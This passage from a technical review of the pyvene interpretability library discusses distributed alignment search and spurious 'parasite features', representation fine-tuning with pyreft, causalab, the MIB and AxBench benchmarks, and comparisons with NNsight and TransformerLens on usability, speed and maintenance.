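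When they then removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found, accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces instead left it at 99.12% on average, with a reported spread of 0.13 points. About 45% of two-digit sums carry a 1 from the ones column, so a model that lost the carry and always assumed 0 would get only about 55% right. The 0.3-point loss is slightly larger than expected from the random trials, but tiny for a variable that is supposed to be essential to the calculation.

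The small drop doesn't prove that Llama-3.1-8B ignores this subspace because, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, models can compensate for parts that a researcher removes. I find another of their controls more convincing. They trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, then by 2, and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. No sensible method of addition works like that, yet every version reached at least 96.6%, so a high score on this test can't be good evidence for the real carry.

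They also examined the learned plane directly by moving activations to points all over it and recording the output. For subject-verb agreement, activations from singular sentences were already in the region where the model writes singular verbs, and those from plural sentences were in the plural region. For the carry, the two groups of sums were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. Plotting the outputs this way is a useful check for anyone who trains a similar map.

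Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for the pure rotations used in ordinary DAS, but under stricter assumptions. A rotation can't amplify, so D has to exceed M + T, and the activations within each class must also vary little along both directions. In most of their experiments, rotations were worse than stretched maps at finding parasite features. GPT2-Medium was an exception. On the absurd grammar rule, the best rotation scored 2.53 and the best stretched map 2.46. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 2.53 means that the swap multiplied the odds of the target verb form by about 13. Ordinary DAS may have found a parasite feature there, though Sutter and colleagues leave the question open.

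Nor do their results show that Llama-3.1-8B has no carry variable. It may have one in a form that no linear map can find.

### What to make of a middling score

Many IIA scores are well above the baseline and well below 100%. Trinley and colleagues, for example, studied how models choose a pronoun for "the technician" when the text also mentions a customer with a different pronoun. A model might reuse the technician's pronoun, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow a stereotype about technicians. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best IIA scores for these three explanations were 0.78, 0.78 and 0.74, respectively, all at layer 8. The explanations often predict the same word, so the scores are hard to interpret. Even on examples designed to isolate the first explanation, the scores were 0.75, 0.69 and 0.71. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms coexist, but accept that a different single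 mechanism might explain the behaviour equally well.

Li and colleagues suggest looking at which pairs of inputs fail. They keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, find an alignment with DAS or a similar method, and test pairs by swapping in both directions. They then search for a large "bucket" of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs pass. Finally, they train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs in the bucket, which tests whether the division holds beyond the original sample.

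Li and colleagues demonstrate this on a small GPT-2 they had trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", which it did with 99.7% accuracy. When they used DAS to search for the final answer, they found an early site with an IIA of about 0.78. In nearly all the inputs in the good bucket, "A and B" was false, so the final answer was the same as C. The site represented C, which is why it had partly matched the final answer. They then repeated the procedure on "A and B" and recovered the rest of the algorithm. They could also rule out "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answers but has different intermediate steps.

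Li and colleagues' test on real facts was less successful, and it shows why the baseline matters. They used a version of DAS that tries to isolate one attribute from others to look for the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B. The overall IIA was only 14.3%. The English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities formed buckets with an IIA of about 98%, but swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would also pass. They conclude that the learned subspace mostly fails when the languages differ.

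The method also requires the researcher to start with a hypothesis, and Li and colleagues tried it mainly on hypotheses with one variable. It is unlikely to expose a parasite feature, because an effective one passes for nearly every pair and leaves almost no failures to examine. To expose one, a researcher would do better to copy the control from the addition experiment and check whether the same kind of map can also "find" a variable that makes no sense.

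## Who uses pyvene, and when do other tools suit better?

Sutter and colleagues, who discovered parasite features, are the clearest example of outside researchers using pyvene. The eight researchers come from ETH Zurich, the University of Texas at Austin and EPFL, and none worked on the pyvene paper. Their use was fairly demanding because they had to write the stretched maps themselves.

Li and colleagues also used pyvene for their interchange interventions when they sorted inputs into buckets. This is weaker evidence of adoption, because Geiger is a co-author and the others are at Stanford, where most of pyvene's developers worked.

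A paper is evidence of use only if its authors say they ran pyvene. Counting every paper that cites pyvene or uses DAS would make the list much longer but less reliable, because people cite software for many reasons, including to compare it with their own, and DAS is short enough to write directly in PyTorch.

### pyreft: fine-tuning by intervention

Stanford NLP's *pyreft*, a library for representation fine-tuning (ReFT), uses pyvene to apply and train its interventions. ReFT trains an intervention that edits a model's activations, rather than changing its weights as ordinary fine-tuning does. The intervention then stays in place whenever someone uses the model. Six of the seven researchers who introduced ReFT in April 2024 had also written the pyvene paper.

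The main version, LoReFT, replaces an activation h with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

This is the DAS formula, except that LoReFT has no source input and calculates the new values from h itself, as Wh + b. W is a matrix and b is a short list of constants (in the DAS formula, b is the base activation). Training adjusts R, W and b until the altered model gives the desired answers.

Stanford NLP's example uses four directions in one layer of Llama-2-7B-chat, where each activation vector has 4,096 numbers. R and W have 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 numbers each and b has 4, for a total of 32,772, or about 0.0005% of the model's 6.7 billion weights.

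Most of this saving comes from intervening in only one place. LoRA, a widely used fine-tuning method that adds a small low-rank matrix to existing weights, needs 32,768 numbers when Stanford NLP apply it at the same rank to one matrix in that layer. More importantly, LoRA affects every token, while ReFT can act at chosen positions, in this example only the last token of the prompt. The edit still affects later tokens, because attention carries information from that position to them. One advantage of LoRA is that a programmer can merge its matrix into the model's weights, so the tuned model needs no extra step when it runs, whereas an edit that applies only at certain positions has to stay separate.

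In the demonstration, Stanford NLP train the model to answer only in emoji by going through ten example exchanges 100 times, which takes 36 seconds. They warn that with so little data the intervention may just memorise the examples, so they try one new question, about whether people find poodles or doodles cuter. The model replies with a dog, a number symbol, a speech bubble and a maple leaf. This doesn't clearly answer the question, but it shows that the model has picked up the format, at least in this case.

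### causalab: from a hypothesis to a set of swaps

*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, or causalab, is a code repository from the interpretability company Goodfire. It lists pyvene as a key dependency and uses it to run interventions on language models.

causalab takes over much of the preparation for a causal abstraction experiment. The researcher writes the hypothesised algorithm as a causal model, which lists the variables, their possible values, which variables depend on which, and a function that computes each one. For two-digit addition, the carry would depend on the two ones digits. The program can then work out what the algorithm would answer after any swap, so nobody has to label thousands of pairs by hand. Other parts of the code generate the pairs and plot the results.

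The researcher must also decide what to swap within an activation vector. causalab offers five methods:

- **Full vector** swaps everything.
- **DAS** learns directions from the causal model's predictions.
- **Desiderata-based masking (DBM)** learns which features to swap and which to leave alone.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the directions along which the activations vary most, without using the causal model.
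- **Sparse autoencoders (SAEs)** are separate networks, trained in advance, that rewrite a vector as a long list of features, few of them active at once.

DBM can select among ordinary coordinates, PCA directions or SAE features, so a researcher can use the same pairs and algorithm to test several ideas about how a model stores a variable.

Goodfire lists only multiple-choice question answering as a current task. It marks three others, including addition, as outdated, so anyone repeating the carry experiment will probably need to repair some code first. Causalab is also not entirely independent of pyvene's developers, since Geiger listed a Goodfire address in the 2026 paper with Li.

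### Do the methods work well?

Two benchmarks that share authors with pyvene test methods that pyvene users are likely to consider, though the benchmarks may not run on pyvene itself.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares ways of finding a causal variable in a language model. It has four tasks: arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and sentences in which the model must identify who received something. Each task has fixed pairs of inputs. A method proposes a location and a set of features, and it succeeds if swapping those features changes the model's output as the algorithm predicts. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

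DAS performed best, while SAE features did no better than ordinary coordinates. However, the test resembles the one DAS trains for, and Sutter and colleagues' spurious carry passed a similar test. The ranking is therefore stronger evidence that DAS finds effective swaps than that it finds the model's real variables.

Stanford NLP's *AxBench* tests how well methods steer two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 towards a chosen concept. Its leaderboard averages each method's scores over four combinations of model and layer. Higher is better, and scores can exceed 1. Asking for the concept in the prompt scores 0.894, ReFT-r1 (a one-direction form of ReFT) scores 0.543, and basic SAEs score 0.165.

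A newer method, HyperSteer, has the highest score, 0.917, but that average covers only two of the four combinations, and prompting scores 0.903 on the same two. A prompt is therefore the better first step for someone who only wants a model to behave differently. An intervention is more useful when the aim is to learn what an activation does, or when a prompt isn't reliable enough.

### Stars and downloads

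On 1 September 2025 pyvene's repository had 800 stars (bookmarks) and 90 forks (copies under other accounts), according to Ecosyste.ms. By March 2026 it had 857 stars and 97 forks on GitHub, so people were still finding the library months after its last release.

These figures are a poor measure of research use, since people can star a repository without installing the software or run it every day without starring it. pyreft had about 1,600 stars in March 2026, nearly twice as many as pyvene, although everyone who runs pyreft also runs pyvene.

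Download counts have similar problems. Ecosyste.ms counted 2,079 downloads in one month in spring 2025, but such totals usually include repeated installations and automated tests. It also found only one published package that depends on pyvene, presumably pyreft. That count would not include causalab, because its users copy the repository instead of installing a package.

### Settings, code or a standard model

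The main alternative for a new project is NNsight. In Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, the researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a tracing block. One of their examples, slightly condensed, sets three numbers inside an MLP of Llama-3.1-8B to 10:

```python
with lm.trace("The truth is the"):
    mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
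    out = lm.output.save()
```

The change acts at the last token and makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". In pyvene, the researcher would put the location and operation in the description, then supply the position, coordinates and value 10 separately. For a single edit like this, the NNsight version is easier to read.

pyvene's format is more useful when a program has to write the descriptions. The settings in Arora's causal tracing experiment, for instance, differed only in component, layer and position, so a loop could fill them in. Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, likewise suggests that pyvene may be easier for causal experiments driven by settings and for large sweeps. Poupart wrote a competing library and had no obvious reason to flatter this one. The same paper's feature table gives pyvene zero ready-to-use methods, which seems harsh for a library with three DAS classes, but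 Poupart chose the table's columns to highlight TDHook's strengths.

NNsight is more flexible than pyvene when an edit doesn't fit a standard type. Inside an NNsight code block, a researcher can compute gradients, change weights or run a training loop.

NNsight can also save an experiment by turning the code in the block into a graph of operations and storing it as JSON, a common text format. The graph contains the positions and values of the edit, so it is a fuller record than pyvene's saved description, which omits the positions.

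Researchers can use pyvene and NNsight together. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that pyvene can run as a layer over NNsight, and pyvene's tutorial lists support for NDIF, the remote service that runs NNsight experiments on shared machines.

TransformerLens converts each model into a standard form, so the same name refers to the same kind of activation in every supported model. This helps when someone wants to repeat an experiment on several models. It works only with transformer language models, so it can't handle the GRU and ResNet examples in pyvene's tutorial. nnterp is built on NNsight and offers similar common names while keeping the original model code. pyvene's short names serve the same purpose for the models they cover.

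### Speed and large models

pyvene's developers acknowledged in their 2024 paper that support for complex interventions made the library less efficient. The cost is hard to see in a simple experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four libraries on a machine with four H100 graphics processors, using activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences. The table gives some of their average times, presumably in seconds.

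| Library | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.529 | 0.352 | 0.073 |
| pyvene | 5.736 | 0.348 | 0.074 |
| NNsight | 5.991 | 0.335 | 0.073 |
| TransformerLens | 20.625 | 0.332 | 0.205 |

pyvene was about 4% slower than NNsight at patching Llama and practically equal on GPT2-XL. TransformerLens took much longer to load, probably because it converts the weights, and nearly three times as long to patch GPT2-XL. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that researchers with their own machines should choose mainly by usability, features and fit with their existing code.

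These results are from 2024, and all four libraries may perform differently now. The test also used a simple patch, while pyvene's developers were concerned with complex intervention schemes. A serial experiment with several sources needs several runs of the model in any library.

Speed also matters less on small models, which many interpretability researchers still used in 2024. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. For much larger models, researchers can use NDIF without loading the weights themselves. In one comparison, experiments on models of 3 billion parameters or more ran faster through NDIF than locally.

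By 2026 some developers were building interpretability tools on vLLM, a system for running language models quickly for many users at once. One such tool, interp-engine, lets users read or change activations at 34 standard points. Its announcement, *Introducing* (Lin, 2026), reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration on the same model, interp-engine finished a generation about seven times faster.

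Both figures come from the tool's maker, and neither comparison includes pyvene. The figures are still relevant because pyvene attaches its hooks to ordinary PyTorch models, which its users often load through Transformers. For steering or collecting activations from thousands of long answers, a vLLM-based tool is probably the better choice. Such a tool doesn't suit DAS and ReFT, which need gradients, because vLLM is designed for running models rather than training them.

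### Is anyone still maintaining it?

PyPI lists 15 pyvene releases from 2024 and two from 2025. By November 2026, there had been no new release for about 18 months. Development also depended heavily on one person. By spring 2025, 17 people had contributed 476 changes, and Ecosyste.ms's distribution score implies that one of them made 347.

Many experiments don't need a newer version of pyvene, because the DAS formula and GPT-2 haven't changed. But pyvene relies on the Transformers library, which does change, and each new model family needs its own lookup table before pyvene's short module names work. Contributors added Gemma 2 in 2024, but version 0.1.8 came out before Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4, so users of those models have to give full module paths.

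Ecosyste.ms' *stanfordnlp/pyvene issues and pull requests* lists the problems users had reported by December 2024. One user found that attention-head interventions failed on models other than GPT-2, and later supplied a fix. Another got an error when using ReFT with RoBERTa, an older text encoder, because pyvene passed the model a setting it didn't accept. The developers had closed both reports, as well as a more serious one that `save` did not store the parameters of trained interventions. That bug is a good reason to avoid very early versions.

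Support for intervening during text generation was less settled. A report titled "Confusion over what generation currently does" was still open, as was a roughly ten-month-old proposal for scheduling interventions during generation. The difficulty is partly inherent, because a position that exists while the model processes the prompt may not exist in the run for the next token.

Anyone using pyvene for generation should test the setup on a short prompt with random sampling switched off. Setting a whole layer's output to zero at one step should leave every earlier token unchanged. If an earlier token changes, the intervention is acting at the wrong time. Recording the versions of pyvene, PyTorch and Transformers with the results is also sensible, since a later update to any of them could stop the code from running.
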